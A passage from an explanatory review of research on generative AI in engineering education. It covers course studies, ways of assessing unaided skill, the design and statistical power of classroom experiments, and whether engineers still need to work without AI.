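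The review also covers some studies that did compare groups. In an introductory thermodynamics course, students who used ChatGPT understood entropy and internal energy better than those who didn't, but some still struggled with complex calculations. In a STEM entrepreneurship course with 36 students, groups that used ChatGPT performed better but had lower critical thinking scores. Adeniranye and colleagues conclude that AI helps when teachers structure its use. Their best example is a randomised trial with 61 chemistry students, in which a version of ChatGPT that required an attempt before giving hints produced better results than the ordinary version. The trial fits their conclusion well, but it is small and not from engineering.

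Contractor and Reyes would not have included course reports without random assignment in their average. Claims about learning in such reports call for more caution than descriptions of what students did.

### Did AI raise the scores?

*GenAI Integration into Engineering Education* (Kozan, Keles and colleagues, 2026) studied an introductory computer systems course whose instructor was trying out generative AI for the first time. Each week for 12 weeks, students attended a lecture and, the next day, solved coding and conceptual problems in teams. They could use Copilot, an AI assistant then running on GPT-4. The researchers compared students' scores on nine exercises, each with three multiple-choice questions, before and after instruction.

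Average scores rose on all nine exercises, and eight of the gains were statistically significant. But every student had access to Copilot, so there was no control group. Students also had lectures, practice and help from teaching assistants, which should have raised their scores even without AI. Kozan and colleagues class six of the nine gains as large, but they compared each student's score with that student's earlier score, so these figures are not comparable with effect sizes from experiments.

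The gains also shrank, from an average of about 0.64 of a question over the first three exercises to 0.38 over the last three. This is consistent with a **novelty effect**, in which people try harder because a tool is new and then lose interest. Kozan and colleagues raise that possibility, and the instructor noticed by mid-semester that students were using Copilot less. But the later exercises covered different topics, and the number of students in the analysis fell from 114 to 39, so the scores alone are not enough to conclude that novelty was the reason.

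A telecommunications course at the Technical University of Madrid had a comparison group. According to *AI-Enhanced PBL and Experiential Learning for Communication and Career Readiness* (2025), the faculty had divided its second-year students into five classes. Three classes (180 students) used AI tools and two (120 students) did not. All five worked on problems and tasks in groups. The course was in English, and teams with AI developed an imaginary company with a website, a market analysis and promotional videos.

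Many of the tools were writing, design or speaking aids. Grammarly and QuillBot correct and rephrase text, Canva helps with graphics, and ElsaSpeak gives feedback on spoken English. Students also used chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, to proofread and generate text. Because the course tested all these tools together, its results cannot show what the chatbots contributed.

| Test (21 questions each) | Classes with AI | Classes without AI |
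|---|---|---|
| Listening | 98.79% | 90.22% |
| Vocabulary and reading | 95.82% | 84.23% |

The second test covered vocabulary for topics such as management styles, job interviews and the parts of a presentation, so a student could do well on it by knowing the right English words. The article's abstract describes this test as a measure of "conceptual understanding", and the text treats both tests as evidence of critical thinking. Practice with language software may well have helped students learn the vocabulary, but their scores are weak evidence of whether they could find a fault in a network.

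Even the gain in English is uncertain. The article reports no scores from before the course, so the classes with AI may already have been better at English. It also reports no test of statistical significance, and its discussion section gives the group sizes as 1,200 and 180 students instead of 180 and 120. It doesn't state whether students could use AI during the tests, which could explain why 180 people averaged almost full marks.

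Other results from Madrid clearly measure assisted performance. In an online forum, students' replies went from short ones with mistakes such as "I am agree" to longer, more careful ones. The researchers present this as progress in communication and thinking, but students were using AI for the forum work, and software that corrects grammar would remove "I am agree" whether or not the student had learned why it was wrong. The researchers also found that 87% of students succeeded at analysing complex situations, but they judged this from websites, videos and infographics that students had made with AI tools.

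Marks from different years of the same course are also hard to compare. *Pre- and Post-AI Adoption* (2026) compares unsupervised work in online engineering courses from 2022–2023 with work from 2024–2025. Higher marks in the later years could reflect more help from chatbots rather than greater skill.

### When the teacher is also the researcher

Teachers who study their own courses know the material and the students, but they also have reasons to hope their idea worked. *Detective scaffolding for within-session reasoning development* (Feng, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example of both. It describes a class on polymers, the long-chain materials that include plastics, in which 80 third-year students spent 90 minutes investigating why a factory that moulds plastic parts was producing more defects. They had data on more than 50 variables, and the teacher had hidden the real cause,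 humid air, among more obvious possible causes.

Students answered four polls as they worked. Of the 52 responses to the first, 71% gave temperature as the cause, which earlier lectures had emphasised, and 21% gave moisture. In the last, all nine teams still taking part chose humidity. Eighty students in teams of three or four would make 20 to 27 teams, so more than half the teams never gave a final answer. The last poll also let teams choose several causes, and the teacher had been giving hints and showing the class its results after each poll.

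Feng and colleagues mention no AI tool in that session. AI appears only in a separate four-hour workshop for 26 school pupils aged 16 and 17. Teams first worked out by hand why phone screens were cracking. They then watched a demonstration of Copilot and could use AI to work out why a football team did badly away from home. Every team that submitted an answer found the main cause in both cases, so the results can't show whether AI improves accuracy. Eight of ten teams found the football case easier, and seven gave AI as the reason, though it was also their second case of the day and on a subject that many teenagers know well.

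The before-and-after confidence ratings come from only ten of these pupils. Their comfort with data and their confidence in explaining AI to a friend each rose by 1.1 points. A workshop on data and AI might be expected to have that effect on volunteers, and results from ten pupils who had not yet started a degree can't be generalized to engineering students.

The polymer researchers were closely involved in what they were assessing. One co-taught the module, and the lead researcher also classified the school teams' written explanations. The paper's first author, a student in the polymer class, calls it "highly engaging" in an account included in the paper. None of this suggests dishonesty, and the student acknowledges that the amount of data was overwhelming for the first 15 to 20 minutes. But a student helping to publish an activity is not a typical member of the class.

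### What students say about becoming engineers

*Being and Becoming an Engineer* (Walker, Krupansky and colleagues, 2025), a University of Michigan study, describes more fully how students see AI, but it does not test their learning. The researchers surveyed 182 students in first-year and upper-level engineering design courses in autumn 2024 and winter 2025, and interviewed 24 of them. Graduate students conducted the interviews because undergraduates might have been less open with their own teachers.

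About 65% of respondents said they rarely or never used AI to develop content knowledge in their engineering courses, yet 70% agreed that it had improved their understanding of complex engineering concepts. Walker and colleagues suggest that students may pick up knowledge while using AI for other purposes. Some may also have been thinking of one or two occasions when a chatbot's explanation helped. Or they may have overestimated their understanding, which a questionnaire cannot detect.

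The same limitation affects a study much closer to Ines's beam exercise. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) describes a mechanics course in which students saw planned demonstrations of AI. About 100 students rated their own understanding at the start of the semester and 99 at the end. These ratings measure whether students feel able to correct their own mistakes, not their actual ability to do so.

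Walker and colleagues also examined professional identity, meaning how students come to think and work in ways that other engineers recognise. Many students wanted AI to support that process without taking it over. One interviewee, Tony, redid homework problems himself after seeing the AI's solution, because he wanted his work to be "something you can reproduce". About 90% of respondents were confident that they could write well without AI, and 66% preferred to write without it.

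*Using GenAI without hindering learning*, Michigan Engineering's summary of the study, reports that 62% of participants worried about AI making certain engineering skills obsolete, while 76% thought being good with AI was crucial for staying competitive. A student who believes both has reason to practise with AI and to doubt whether practising without it will be useful. No participants reported being taught how to use AI, beyond course rules about authorship and plagiarism.

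### How students divide the work with AI

Teachers' accounts of their own courses are better evidence of how students use AI than of what they learn from it. The most detailed accounts come from *To Use or to Refuse?*, which describes a 13-week first-year design course at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. About 500 engineering and architecture students worked in teams of four or five. Each team found a problem on campus, interviewed the people it affected and built a working prototype.

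The teachers introduced AI methods for every stage of the design process, but also taught students to consider not using them. Teams reflected on whether they had used AI as a tool for a specific task, used it as a teammate to criticise and debate ideas, or decided against using it. A team could claim 60 Singapore dollars for AI subscriptions if it kept a log of these decisions. Teams could also enter a competition with a short illustrated account.

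Students mostly used AI for work that was slow or unfamiliar. One team used it to turn rough sketches into realistic images in under an hour instead of days. Others had it write pieces of code or find faults in their electronics. Several teams chose not to use AI for work that depended on understanding people. One used it to analyse sentiment during interviews, but not in follow-up interviews or when mapping what users felt. Another team designed its product's appearance by hand because AI designs looked generic.

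The researchers conclude that labelling AI's role helps students make better decisions about it, but they had no comparison group taking the same course without the labels. Only 13 of roughly 100 to 125 teams handed in logs, and eight entered the competition. These were probably the teams most interested in AI. Entrants were also asked to discuss all three roles, which gave them a reason to look for a time when they had refused AI. The logs therefore show that first-year students can give sensible reasons for refusing AI, but not how often they do so unprompted.

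Students elsewhere used AI for different tasks. At Michigan, interviewees used it mainly for mathematics and physics, and when they used it for writing, it was more for editing than for ideas. The first-year writing course restricted AI-generated text, which may partly explain this pattern. By contrast, engineering students surveyed for *IF AI WRITES, WHO THINKS?* (2026) said they used AI mostly to organise, draft and clarify their writing. Course rules and assignments seem to shape these habits, so teachers should not assume that their own students use AI like those in a published study.

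### Where students go wrong

Lack of time leads students to delegate work to AI, even when they know the drawbacks. Tim, another Michigan interviewee, said that when time was short in physics, he and others submitted the AI's answers and planned to "go back and try to learn the content afterwards". According to Michigan Engineering, students who postponed learning in this way rarely came back to it. Such delays can begin to keep students from developing their skills. Some students also used AI summaries of slides or lecture transcripts instead of going to class.

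Other mistakes come from knowing too little to judge an answer. A student team in Singapore building a portable projector asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek for a parts list and bought everything on it. Several parts didn't work together or were too hard to use, and the team spent much more than planned. Because the parts visibly failed, the students learned to check AI's suggestions with experts and test them before making decisions.

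A correct answer can also hide a missing skill. Another Singapore team, all new to coding, reported that AI had successfully debugged their program. The working program does not show that any of them could now find a bug alone. In the Trio experiment, this was the skill on which chatbot users fell furthest behind.

In a group interview, the seven teaching assistants in Kozan and colleagues' course said that students were surprised, and some of them excited, to be allowed to use AI. But the assistants could not be sure that students were using it properly, which one of them called "a thin layer of not knowing". They had seen some hilariously wrong answers, and students grew frustrated when long conversations with the AI cut off. One assistant thought the tool was little more useful than a "glorified search engine". Better models probably avoid many of these wrong answers without making it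 easier to tell how a student reached a right one.

The assistants also noticed that some of the hardest-working students avoided AI and looked for answers in the textbook or on forums. This is another reason not to judge the tool by comparing users with non-users in an ordinary class.

The instructor had chosen Copilot partly for tutoring, and liked that it encouraged a dialogue instead of giving direct answers. Students told him ChatGPT was better. During one exercise, he watched a student photograph the problem with a phone and get an answer from another tool. This is only one incident, but it suggests that choosing the software gives a teacher little control over which tools students use.

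### Routines that work in a classroom

Course reports can also show whether a teaching routine is practical, which matters to a teacher with hundreds of students. Teachers in the Singapore course asked each team to log which AI platform it had used and why, what role the AI had played, and how that had affected time, quality or ethics. A team can do this on one spreadsheet. If every team had claimed its allowance, the subscriptions would have cost 6,000 to 7,500 Singapore dollars. Reading more than a hundred logs would take far longer than reading 13, and students might write less honestly if the logs counted towards their marks.

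Teachers can also have students work by hand before using AI. The school workshop fitted both into one afternoon-length session, and the pupils could then say what AI had added because they had something to compare it with. In the computer systems course, the instructor showed the class how to solve coding problems with AI and evaluate its output. He also asked the teaching assistants to let students try a problem before giving them any answers. Some assistants thought one introductory session on AI was not enough and that students needed help throughout the semester.

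Longer projects need more structure. Students in a graduate software engineering class tried systematic literature reviews with and without AI. These reviews collect and assess all the research on a question. *Observing the Conduct of Systematic Reviews with Generative AI Support* (2026) reports that the students worked more fluently with AI but sometimes checked its output only superficially. The stages of the review stayed separate only if the teacher set explicit checkpoints and had students record their decisions. Without training in AI beforehand, students paid more attention to the tool than to the review.

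Rules can differ between assignments within the same course. *ASSESSING STUDENTS OR THEIR AI TEAMMATES?* (2026), which covers more than 400 students at five institutions in Europe and Singapore, sorts uses of AI into required, prohibited, reported and allowed. A mechanics teacher could prohibit AI for the first three beam problems, allow it for checking the next three, and require it for a task where students look for errors in an AI-written design. The labels make her expectations clear, but she still could not enforce the prohibition on homework.

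None of these routines gives students more time. Tim already knew he should learn the physics, so a log or a coloured label might not have changed what he did on the night of the deadline. The Michigan researchers recommend less stressful courses that leave students time to engage with the material. That could mean setting four beam problems instead of ten and giving students class time to start them.

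## How can a teacher test whether a student has the skill?

Marking homework is no longer a reasonable way to find out what a student can do, because AI can now do most standard coursework.

That was not yet true in 2023. White and colleagues had undergraduates paste questions from ten engineering courses at Texas A&M into the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The undergraduates were new to the subjects, so they used the tool much as a novice would, and they did not reword the questions. The teachers who had set the work marked the answers. On two fluid mechanics midterms with a pass mark of 70, ChatGPT scored 42 and 52 out of 100, while the class averaged 77.7 and 71.8.

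ChatGPT lost some of those marks because it could not see the figures. It also made physics mistakes. In an introductory flight course, it treated air moving at 260 metres per second as incompressible, although that is about three-quarters of the speed of sound. It did well on definitions and on a coding assignment. Its piece of writing about building processes just passed, with 70% against a class average of 94%. A teacher in 2023 could still take a good fluid mechanics solution as some evidence that the student understood it.

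These marks are now out of date. Current chatbots can read figures, and the best of them solve textbook trusses reliably. AI agents can also do the clicking and posting that an online course requires. *Agentic AI Can Complete Whole Courses for Students. Now What?* (Scapin, 2026) describes an agent called Einstein that logs into Canvas, a widely used course website, and completes entire courses. 张, citing a report in *Nature*, describes a similar case at Tsinghua University, where Yan Lixiang built an online course with an AI agent and found that the agent could do every assignment, answer the questions and join the discussions, so a student would not have to think at all. The Tsinghua account gives no marks, so it doesn't show how good the agent's work was.

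A teacher might respond by setting work that AI still does badly. *AcademiClaw* (2026) collects 80 tasks that the agents of early 2026 struggled with, drawn from students' own academic work in more than 25 fields. Newer agents may already manage many of them, so a teacher who relies on such tasks would have to look for new ones every few months.

Teachers can't rely on detection software either. Fan considers it too unreliable, and too unfair to some groups of students, to measure learning. Changing what counts as evidence is safer. In *Agentivism*, Yan and Gašević (2026) propose judging learning by what a student can later explain, adapt and apply with less help than before.

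El Helbawy and Bogatin (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Undergraduate Electrical and Computer Engineering Education*, want engineering teachers to assess whether students can tell when the available evidence is good enough to act on. In their survey of 178 students, 86% said they critically evaluated ChatGPT's responses, but 39% said they sometimes struggled to tell whether a response was correct. They argue that whether AI helps students or hides a lack of understanding depends more on how assessments are designed than on access to AI. This is plausible, but students' reports of their own habits can't establish it.

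### Six tests, and what each can miss

For Ines, who is learning to design steel beams, a teacher could use any of these:

| Test | Example | What success shows | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised exam without AI | She designs a beam for a new span | She can do it now | Whether she will remember it |
| Delayed retest | She designs another one weeks later | The skill has lasted | The effect of revision in between |
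| Transfer problem | She designs a balcony beam held at one end only | She can adapt the method | Whether a failure comes from one missing fact |
| Oral exam | She defends her choice of section | She understands her own decisions | Ability hidden by nerves or weak English |
| Find-the-error task | She checks an AI design that is strong enough but sags too much | She can criticise a finished solution | Whether she could produce one |
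| Record of work | She hands in drafts and chat logs | How she reached the answer | Whether she could do it again alone |

**Supervised exams** are the most direct measure of what students can do unaided, but the supervision is essential. *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (2026) notes that browser extensions and tools that read images have made it easier to get outside help in an online exam.

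Some courses now give frequent short exams. 樊 (2026), in *AI时代，大学如何倒逼学生夺回“思考主权”*, reports that East China Normal University has added tests to its mathematics degree courses so that students do the necessary practice themselves, and has built software to help with marking. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) describes a course that replaced lectures with weekly closed-book tests. AI agents draft the tests and marking guides and do a first round of marking, and the instructor reviews every draft before students see it. Without such help, weekly tests would be too much work for many teachers.

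**A delayed retest** works best as a surprise, since students who know about it can revise. Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui (2025) with 120 students. On a surprise test 45 days later, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. An exam on the last day of teaching could not have shown whether the gap lasted that long.

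**A transfer problem** identifies students who have memorised a formula. Suppose the balcony beam is 2 metres long, fixed to the wall at one end, and carries 10 kilonewtons per metre. The largest bending moment is at the wall and equals *wL*²/2, or 20 kilonewton-metres. A student who applies *wL*²/8 from the earlier exercise gets 5, a quarter of the real value. A transfer problem is too ambitious if it needs a concept the course never taught, because a low mark then reflects the gap in teaching as much as the student's skill.

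A find-the-error task should include correct designs. Suppose Ines checks ten AI-generated designs, five of them faulty. If she rejects all ten, she catches every faulty design but hasn't shown that she can tell faulty designs from sound ones. The teacher needs to count both the faulty designs she catches and the sound designs she rejects.

**Records of work** are useful for feedback and for starting a conversation. 樊 reports that students in a writing course at Shanghai Jiao Tong University may ask AI for three openings but must choose one, explain the choice, and hand in their drafts and full revision history. An AI could invent a convincing history, which may be one reason the teacher, Ryan Thorpe, also gives more weight to an oral defence.

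### What oral exams cost

When two students hand in the same correct design, an oral exam can show whether each of them understands it. 张 relays reports from American teachers whose students could get AI to write working code but could not explain why it was written that way. Some of those teachers now also assess students on spoken answers.

Good follow-up questions are hard to improvise. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026), about an AI that questions physics students, recommends changing one variable at a time, keeping the student's own wording and getting the student to commit to an answer before explaining it. A human examiner could do the same. If Ines has chosen the 270-millimetre section for her 6-metre beam, the examiner might ask whether it would still pass at 7 metres. It would be strong enough, but it would sag about 26 millimetres, and the limit is about 19. A student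 who understands that sag grows much faster than bending moment as the span increases can predict which check will fail before calculating anything.

The usual objection to oral exams is the staff time they take. For a class of 120, a 15-minute exam with five minutes to write up the mark takes one examiner 40 hours. Marking 120 written scripts at 15 minutes each takes 30 hours. An oral exam with one examiner may therefore not take much more staff time than a written one, but a second examiner raises the total to 80 hours. Oral exams are also harder to schedule, and students who go early can tell their friends the questions.

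A teacher can save time by questioning a random quarter of the class each week, for five minutes each, about that week's homework. This takes two and a half hours a week, and each student can expect about three turns over 12 weeks. Because students don't know who will be picked next, they all have some reason to understand what they hand in.

Reliability is the bigger unknown. It is the share of the differences between students' marks that reflects real differences in ability, as opposed to a lucky question or a generous examiner. Published evidence on it for engineering oral exams seems thin, but standard test theory gives an idea of what to expect. If one question has a reliability of 0.4, four comparable questions together have

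(4 × 0.4) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.73

One long conversation about a single beam is therefore a poor basis for a large part of a grade, even though it may reveal a lot. A department could check whether its examiners agree by having two of them separately mark the same 30 recordings.

An AI examiner would save much of the staff time, but it can't verify who is answering. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* acknowledges that a student could score well if another person supplied the answers in real time. Someone still has to supervise the exam where that matters.

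### A course experiment, step by step

These tests can show whether Ines has the skill. To find out whether AI helped her learn it or kept her from learning it, a teacher needs a comparison group, which most published course reports lack. Suppose a teacher wants to know whether four weeks of beam practice with an ordinary chatbot leaves students better or worse at designing beams alone.

1. **Fix the question in advance.** Write down which test is the main one, when it will take place and which groups will be compared. Otherwise it is tempting to pick whichever of six tests gives the most interesting result.
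2. **Give a pretest without AI.** It records what students could already do, which is the only way to distinguish erosion from failure to develop.
3. **Assign students at random.** Rank them by pretest score, pair neighbours, and let a computer send one of each pair to the chatbot group.
4. **Keep the practice comparable.** Both groups get the same problems, the same time and the same notes. The control group should have the help it would normally have, such as a teaching assistant. Supervised sessions make it possible to see who used what.
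5. **Test everyone without AI.** Use new problems, and have someone mark them who doesn't know which group each student was in.
6. **Test again after a delay.** Use more new problems, some of them transfer problems.
7. **Set a task with AI available to everyone.** An open-ended design brief would show whether practising alone left students worse at working with AI, which is also something employers may care about. This comes last so that it does not affect the unaided tests.
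8. **Compare the groups as assigned.** Students in the chatbot group who never opened it still count as members of that group, since leaving them out would bring back the problem of self-selection.

If the test after practice is harder than the pretest, students will seem to have got worse. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) suggests rotating matched sets of questions, so that one student's pretest is another's final test.

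Homework marks cannot replace a pretest. Fan reanalysed chatbot conversations and grades from 181 university students. The students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than in supervised exams, but the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes. Fan concluded that the gap could not be attributed to AI.

### How many students it takes

**Power** is the chance that an experiment will give a statistically significant result if a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With the usual 5% threshold and two equal groups, the number of students needed in each group is roughly

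*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the effect size in SD, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of students. The table uses a slightly more exact calculation, and its last column allows for one student in five dropping out.

| Effect to detect | Students per group at the end | Students per group at the start |
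|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 1,571 | 1,964 |
| 0.2 SD | 394 | 493 |
| 0.4 SD | 100 | 125 |
| 0.8 SD | 26 | 33 |

Contractor and Reyes averaged the effects from 14 experiments other than their own and got 0.19 SD. To detect an effect that small, a teacher would need more than 400 students per group. With a class of 52 split in half, a teacher can reliably detect only an effect of at least about 0.8 SD, which would be remarkably large for a few weeks of practice.

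When a small course trial does find an impressive, significant effect, it has probably overestimated that effect. If the true effect is 0.2 SD, a trial with a class of 52 has only about an 11% chance of a significant result. To be significant, the measured difference has to be at least 0.56 SD, nearly three times the true effect.

Trattner points out that a non-significant difference does not show that two kinds of practice are equally good. To claim that they are, researchers should decide beforehand what range of differences is too small to matter, then check that the whole 90% confidence interval falls inside it. Suppose a department chooses 0.2 SD in either direction. With 100 students per group, the interval extends about 0.23 SD on each side of the result, so even a measured difference of zero would not establish that the two are equally good.

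A good pretest reduces the number of students needed. If pretest and final scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the pretest removes about half the unexplained variation, so 200 students per group can give the same statistical power as 400 without the adjustment. Assigning whole tutorial groups instead of individuals increases the number needed. Most departments would still have to combine data from several years or several universities to detect a difference of 0.2 SD.

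### Is it fair to withhold AI from half the class?

Students in the control group may object that their classmates are getting help they can't have. Students in the chatbot group could object too, since ordinary chatbots lowered later unaided scores in some earlier experiments. Nobody knows beforehand which group will be worse off. That uncertainty is the main ethical justification for the experiment, though it doesn't help a student whose marks suffer.

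A **crossover design** deals with much of the problem by giving everyone both treatments:

| | Weeks 1–3: beam design | Weeks 4–6: bolted connections |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Chatbot | No AI |
| Group B | No AI | Chatbot |

Students take an unaided test at the end of each topic. By week 6, everyone has had the chatbot for one topic and practised without it for the other. If the chatbot affects both topics about equally, neither group has an advantage in total marks.

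This design also needs far fewer students because it compares each student with herself. If students' scores on the two topics correlate at 0.5, detecting an effect of 0.2 SD takes about 200 students in total instead of nearly 800.

A crossover assumes that the first three weeks don't affect the next three. Group A might get used to delegating to the chatbot and then practise half-heartedly without it, which would make the "No AI" weeks look worse than they should. The topics also have to be fairly independent. Bending moments followed by deflection would be a bad choice, since a student who learned little about the first would struggle with the second whichever group she was in. Because all the students end up with the same exposure to AI, a crossover can't show the effect of using it for a whole year.

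Consent matters in either design. Fan recommends that research linking students' chats to their results let students opt out without academic penalty, and that researchers, not the instructors who grade them, control the data.

### Separating what AI adds now from what it leaves behind

Trattner's protocol is for people who use AI to check factual claims, but an engineering course could adapt it. It uses two quantities. The **epistemic transfer effect** is the difference in later unaided performance between people who practised in different ways. The **tool-removal cost** is the difference between people's performance with the tool and without it after practice.

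Trattner compares four randomly assigned kinds of practice. For beams, they might be:

- a chatbot that shows its solution straight away;
- a chatbot that shows the relevant data and requires an answer from the student before it shows the same solution;
- practice on the same problems without AI;
- an unrelated activity of the same length.

Students first take an immediate test, with random assignment of who can use the AI on which problems. Then, 7 to 14 days later, everyone takes an unaided test with problems that differ to varying degrees from the ones they practiced. In engineering, a near problem might be a beam with a new span, and an intermediate one might be the balcony beam. A far problem could be selecting a pump when one option delivers enough water but exceeds the noise limit. It doesn't involve bending, but it requires the same habit of checking every requirement.

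The two control groups give different measures of the transfer effect, as a hypothetical example of Trattner's shows. Suppose people who practised with AI later get 70% right on their own, those who practised without it also get 70%, and those with no extra practice get 60%. Suppose also that having the AI available right after practice adds 20 percentage points. The transfer effect is then zero compared with unaided practice, and 10 points compared with no practice. People learned as much with the AI as without it, and the extra 20 points last only while they can use it. The AI would have looked very effective for teaching if the study had included only the no-practice group, and might have looked useless with only the unaided group.

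People learn from taking the immediate test, which complicates the results of the delayed one. Trattner suggests that a random part of each group skip the immediate test, so that the delayed test can also measure the effect of practice alone. Each such addition requires more students, so a single course would probably have to drop the immediate test and keep the delayed one.

### The gap between usage data and learning data

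Experiments like these measure what people can do after using AI, but only in particular settings and with hundreds of students at most. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but these come largely from skilled work and show what people ask for and get, not what they can do afterwards. Fan calls this mismatch between the two kinds of data the **stock–formation gap**, where "stock" is skill that people already have and use AI to apply, and "formation" is the process of acquiring it.

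Fan's notation makes clear what is missing. *Y* is the immediate output, such as Ines's finished homework. *K*₀ is her unaided ability before a period of AI use and *K*₁ her unaided ability after it, so the quantity of interest is

Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

If Ines scores 40 on the pretest, 90 on homework with AI and 45 on the final unaided test, her score with AI (*Y*) is 90, but her gain from pretest to final test (Δ*K*) is only 5. A company's records could provide some information about *Y* but none about Δ*K*.

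Fan also distinguishes the kind of help a tool is set up to give from the share of the thinking the student does. A student can click through hints without thinking, or check a complete solution line by line. The experiments so far have randomised at most the kind of help, so the popular explanation that results depend on who does the thinking is still a well-supported guess.

Fan proposes recruiting students who use a general-purpose assistant in ordinary coursework and, with their consent, linking their conversations to three unaided tests on the same topics: one immediate, one delayed and one with new kinds of problem. Fan expects effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and detecting them would require thousands of students. Because these students would still choose how to use the assistant, a parallel experiment would randomly assign students to receive answers, hints, feedback on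 their attempts or an evaluation of those attempts. Fan notes that the major assistants already have learning modes built on such principles, but as of mid-2026 found no published evaluation of what students learn from any of them.

### Reading how students rely on a chatbot

Fan's plan depends on measuring *A* from records of what students did. *RelianceScope* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how that could work. In the study, 91 undergraduates in computer science, electrical engineering and related fields spent 20 minutes building a to-do list app with a chatbot's help. The researchers recorded both the conversations and every change to the code, because you can't tell from a chat log alone whether a student copied a reply or reworked it.

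The researchers divided each conversation into segments about one piece of knowledge, and rated each segment twice:

| | Asking for help | Using the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | "Complete this function" | Pastes the code in |
| Active | Asks about a specific error | Changes the code or asks what it means |
| Constructive | Asks for a hint or an example, not the answer | Writes her own version from the idea |

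Combining the two ratings gives nine patterns. In the 79 chat logs, 44% of the 427 segments were passive on both ratings. Students relied on the chatbot in much the same way whether or not they already knew the material, so they were apparently not saving their effort for what they still had to learn.

Such coding takes a lot of work and is imperfect. Even in the fourth round, after discussing earlier disagreements, the coders agreed on only 84% of the ratings for asking and 72% of those for using the reply. Language models could do some of the work, and were best at spotting passive behaviour. But a tool's logs show only how students used that tool. The team had to leave out 11 logs because the students had copied code from somewhere else, presumably another chatbot.

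Jin and colleagues also looked for links between these patterns and scores on a ten-question test after the activity. Students scored higher if they asked vague questions but then wrote their own code than if they asked specific questions but accepted the replies as given. Replacing one segment of the second kind with one of the first was associated with a score about one point higher. Only differences between patterns can be interpreted, not the separate figure for each, because the nine pattern counts add up to the total number of segments, which was also in the statistical model.

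If the link is real, a teacher should pay more attention to what students do with an answer than to how well they phrase the question. But the students chose their own way of working, and they took the test online, minutes after the activity. The test repeated the pretest's ten questions, and the average score was 9, so it could hardly distinguish good students from very good ones. Having students build a new app two weeks later, in a supervised room without the chatbot, would have been a much better test of who had learned to write one.

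## Do engineers still need to be able to work without AI?

Testing Ines without a chatbot assumes that she will need to work without one. Some people disagree, arguing that engineers will always have AI at work, so a degree should assess what they can achieve with it.

### The case for judging engineers with their tools

Exams that ban AI often still allow other tools. Students can bring a calculator and a table of steel sections, and nobody expects them to work out every section modulus by hand. One view is that AI is just another tool, so banning it is as arbitrary as banning the table. Suppose Ines scores 60 alone and 95 with AI, while Tomás scores 80 alone and 85 with AI. A client who wants a safe floor should prefer Ines, but Tomás would rank first in an exam without AI.

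AI agents have made this case much stronger. They can plan a job, carry out the steps and check the result, and one already completes whole online courses. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta told a conference that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patent applications to human ones in blind tests. If agents are also better at standard engineering calculations, students could use the time they spend practising those calculations to learn how to question a client or compare designs.

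This argument is weaker, however, if an agent does the whole design, because Ines and Tomás will both score 95 and the score won't measure what either of them can do. A client pays an engineer for the difference she makes to the result, so her value to the client depends on what she can add to the work of a very good agent.

### Finding errors and answering for the design

People usually argue that engineers still need to be able to work without AI because someone has to catch its mistakes. That argument is convincing as long as people are better than AI at catching them, but they may not always be.

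Suppose an agent produces 1,000 beam designs, 20 of them unsafe. A separate AI checker catches 18 of the 20, and an engineer working alone would catch only 12. She may still be useful if she catches one of the two that the AI missed, which depends on whether she and the AI make different mistakes. If both rely on the same faulty brief, she may add nothing. If she also wrongly rejects 5% of the 980 safe designs, she sends back 49 of them. That may be justified to prevent a collapse, but not to prevent a slightly bouncy floor.

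People are most likely to catch what the AI misses when they have information it was not given. *Redefining Experiential Learning and Curriculum Design in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (El Helbawy and Bogatin, 2026) describes electrical and computer engineering students whose AI-written code performed each function correctly but conflicted with the hardware or with the timing of the whole system. An agent with access to the hardware and its documentation could find many of these conflicts itself, so people's advantage will probably shrink.

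Nordqvist (2026) explains in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that the US patent office issued guidance in 2024 that lawyers' existing duties still apply when they use AI, including the duty to check what they submit. An engineer who signs a design has a similar duty. Better AI does not remove that duty, because it concerns who is responsible for the work.

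But the duty doesn't require her to be able to redo everything by hand. Engineers already sign designs based on software that solves thousands of equations at once. They check the results in simpler ways, such as by confirming that the support reactions add up to the total load and that the sag is about what a quick formula predicts. An unaided exam on simple beams tests whether Ines can make these checks, which is a good reason to keep it, but not to make her practise every calculation an agent can do.

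### Does checking depend on having done the work?

Another reply is that people can only check work if they have the knowledge that practice builds. Some evidence supports this. In the Trio experiment, programmers who had learned with a chatbot fell furthest behind on finding bugs. El Helbawy and Bogatin report that students who didn't understand their AI-generated components built them quickly but struggled to work out why the components failed. Teams that recorded their prompts, changes and checks were better at fixing errors, though they may have been better organised anyway.

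Expertise also seems to help people direct agents. *Who the Agent Rewards* summarises a June 2026 Anthropic analysis of agent coding sessions from about 235,000 people. The verified success rate was 15% for novices and 28–33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. Experts may have chosen different tasks, so expertise may not explain the whole gap.

The evidence is different for tools that only make suggestions. A Brookings essay arguing that AI removes the conditions in which people build expertise cites a study of 5,000 customer service workers. AI assistance made novice and low-skilled workers 34% more productive but hardly helped the most experienced. A novice can use a good suggested reply without much expertise, but an AI agent that takes many steps leaves her with much more to check.

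All this supports the view that knowledge matters, but it doesn't show that students have to acquire it by working without AI. El Helbawy and Bogatin argue that the most valuable learning now happens when students test and interpret AI output rather than when they produce a first solution. Their evidence comes from a student survey, project work, students' records of their AI use and teachers' observations. It shows where students put their effort and where they thought they learned most, but not whether they learned more than they would have by doing the work themselves.

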